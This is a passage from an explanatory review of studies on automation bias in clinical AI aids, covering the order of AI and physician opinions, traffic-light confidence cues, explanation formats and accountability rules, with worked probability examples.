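*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested when to show AI advice to physicians, using 70 American participants. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other first diagnosed the case using conventional resources, then consulted the AI and kept or revised their answers.

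| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| **Second-opinion group, before AI** | 75% | |
| **AI as second opinion** | 82% | 688 seconds |
| **AI as first opinion** | 85% | 631 seconds |
| **AI alone** | 87% | |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient.

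This result may not count against deciding first, because the AI was better at these cases than the physicians were. Any workflow that made them rely on it more would tend to raise their scores, and would tend to lower them if the AI were worse than the physicians. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order protects physicians better when the advice is wrong.

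When clinicians decide before seeing the AI's advice, harm from the advice is easier to detect because their answers can be compared before and after. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. Some of those changes might have happened on a second look without AI. The same comparison is impossible for the first-opinion group, because those physicians never recorded an opinion of their own. A hospital that wants to audit the effect of its aid therefore has a good reason to ask for the clinician's judgement first, at least in a sample of cases.

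Committing to an answer does not stop people from abandoning it, however, as the eardrum study showed.

Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that would add 19 to 31 minutes, although the study used written cases and times may differ in a clinic.

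The order also affects the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the AI even though the AI had been instructed to disregard it.

When an AI has seen a doctor's diagnosis, its agreement can look like stronger confirmation than it is. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of her cases. If an independent AI gives the same diagnosis 85% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement raises her chance of being right to 96%. If the AI has read her diagnosis and agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement raises the chance to only 85%. She can avoid this problem by writing down her diagnosis but leaving it out of the first prompt.

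Another argument for deciding first applies to trainees. In the opinion piece *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen warns of "never-skilling", in which junior doctors fail to develop a skill because the AI always produces the first list of diagnoses. Neither of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. If Nguyen is right, spending an extra minute per case could be worthwhile during training even when it doesn't improve accuracy that day.

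### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A cue on the screen takes less time than a separate decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light cue for each recommendation.

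According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were to rate their confidence in each recommendation. GPT-5.1 had also generated the recommendations. The light would be red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 15 points on each of them. Planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, so cues like these might recover roughly half of the loss, though the two trials used different models and physicians.

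It's unclear which cue helped. The accuracy figure probably helped less, since general messages about error rates had only small effects on Vicente and Matute's volunteers. It was also a poor guide to these cases, because half of the recommendations contained errors.

Oddly, the colour rule can turn the light from orange to red when the model improves. If the average confidence in a recommendation is 88%, the light is orange when the model's test accuracy is 85%, but red when a better version scores 90%. The rule also treats stated confidence as a probability, which makes sense only if the rating models are well calibrated.

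### When the rating is wrong

A green light on wrong advice could do more harm than no light at all, because the doctor then has two apparent reasons to accept it. Suppose she accepts 50% of wrong recommendations without a light, 20% with a red light and 70% with a green one. (This leaves out orange.) If the light is red for a share *q* of the wrong recommendations, she accepts

0.2*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.7 − 0.5*q*

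of them. The light helps only if this is less than 0.5, which means that it must be red for more than 40% of the wrong advice. If the rating models share the adviser's blind spot for one group of patients and the light is red for only 10% of the errors in that group, she accepts 65% of those errors instead of 50%.

Testing a traffic light with planted errors may overstate how well it works. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes that it had not made and might easily recognise. In ordinary use, the errors would come from the model's own weaknesses, and a second model trained on similar text might miss them too. A fairer test would report how often the light was green for real errors.

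Red lights on correct advice cause harm too. Suppose an aid is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and the light is red for 10% of the correct recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. Of the 130 red lights, only 35 would be on wrong advice. A doctor who rejected everything marked red would lose 95 correct recommendations to avoid 35 errors, and one who investigated all 130 would soon tire of it. In the trial, half of the advice was wrong, so false red lights could do less harm.

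### Do clinicians use explanations to check?

A rating alerts a doctor to a possible problem, and an explanation is supposed to help her identify it. But the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. One possible reason is that people don't examine explanations more closely when they need to.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) studied 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room. Each doctor examined a mannequin and its charts and chose doses of fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the doses.

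The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong without turning to the explanations to work out what it was, although 19 people are too few to rule out a modest increase in looks at the explanations.

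They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. A hospital that chose a type of explanation based on staff preferences could easily choose the wrong one.

Explanations can also increase confidence more than accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with a model's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and a list of the factors behind it.

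| | Average error in dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 1.14 units | 7.2 |
| **With suggested dose** | 1.01 units | 7.8 |
| **With dose and explanation** | 0.89 units | 8.5 |

Adding the explanation did not improve accuracy significantly over showing the suggested dose alone. Clinicians also saw the same patients each time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Senior clinicians became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

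For ten cases, the researchers kept the model's dose but shuffled the explanation so that the factors no longer matched their effects. The explanation's benefit shrank or turned into harm, especially for the four junior clinicians. This shows that the explanation's content mattered to them, but it's less clear that it misled them, because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and a nonsensical explanation ought to make a clinician less confident. If she then rejects a good dose, the faulty explanation has caused under-reliance.

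### Lists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats for an LLM's explanations. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without an LLM. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. The table gives ranges because the results varied with whether the explanation was correct.

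| | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| **List of five** | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| **Step by step** | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists "followed" the list if they gave the diagnosis it ranked first. They followed its mistakes at least twice as often as mistakes in the other formats, even though doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others.

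The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. It may help compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of its advantage was that GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that accounted for whether the advice was right, but not a significant one when the researchers compared only the cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong. The formats also failed on different cases, and each failed on only four to seven of the 20, so the figures for wrong advice partly depend on which cases each format got wrong.

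### When an explanation helps and when it only persuades

An explanation helps a doctor check advice only if it tends to be less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor finds the explanation convincing in a share *h* of cases where the advice is right and a share *m* of cases where the advice is wrong. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds that the advice is right by *h*/*m*.

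An aid might be right 90% of the time, with explanations that convince a clinician in 95% of the cases where it is right and 90% of those where it is wrong. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the advice is right from 90% to only 90.5%, but it will probably raise her confidence by much more. If the explanations instead convinced her in only 30% of the cases where the aid is wrong, a convincing one would raise the chance to 97% and an unconvincing one would lower it to 39%. These explanations would help her decide which patients to look at again.

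One physician in the first-or-second-opinion trial caught an error by comparing the AI's reasoning with the patient's record. The reasoning included a claim that the patient had a fever, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. A general statement that the overall picture strongly supports infection would have given her nothing specific to look up.

A doctor can check an explanation only if it refers to something outside the model, such as a measurement, a visible feature of the scan or a line in the notes. The doctor also needs the time and skill to check it. Even then, as with an LLM's summary, checking what an explanation contains won't reveal what it leaves out.

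*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective results. Heatmaps and other methods that mark the influential parts of an image more often improved opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. One possible reason is that a similar case or a named feature is easier to check than a coloured area. But the review describes the research as methodologically fragile. The intensive care doctors also gave their lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, to the explanation based on training examples, so staff may not ask for the kind of explanation that has the better results.

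Explanations take time to read. The step-by-step answers in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. The extra reading may be worthwhile for a difficult scan, but few doctors would do it for every routine one.

### Instructions and descriptions

An aid can recommend an action or only describe its findings. In 2022, Hammaad Adam and colleagues compared the two approaches with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental-health emergency. When a biased model recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were as unbiased as they had been without it.

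A description leaves the clinician to decide what to do, which may be why it had less influence. For the same reason, it may do less to correct a clinician who is wrong. Participants in this experiment started with no bias for the model to correct, so the result doesn't show how much good advice clinicians would disregard if it were phrased as a description.

Descriptions can also mislead without any instruction attached, as some of the cancer-risk estimates did in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study. Wording may matter more when the model recommends the wrong action than when its description is wrong.

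### Accountability

In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions on a simulated flying task made fewer automation bias errors than students who were not. Doctors are already accountable for their decisions and, unlike the students, have a licence and patients to lose, so reminding them that they are accountable may add little.

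A hospital can still choose which decisions it asks staff to justify. Requiring a reason only when doctors override the aid encourages over-reliance, because accepting the advice is easier. But if managers investigate only cases in which doctors followed wrong advice, doctors are safer rejecting advice and may order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

Asking clinicians to give reasons for a random sample of their decisions, including both accepted and rejected recommendations, would avoid favouring either choice. For a doctor who sees 30 recommendations a day, explaining one in ten at two minutes each would take six minutes a day. No experiment described here has tested such a rule with clinicians, and a trial would need to count how often they rejected correct advice as well as how often they accepted wrong advice.
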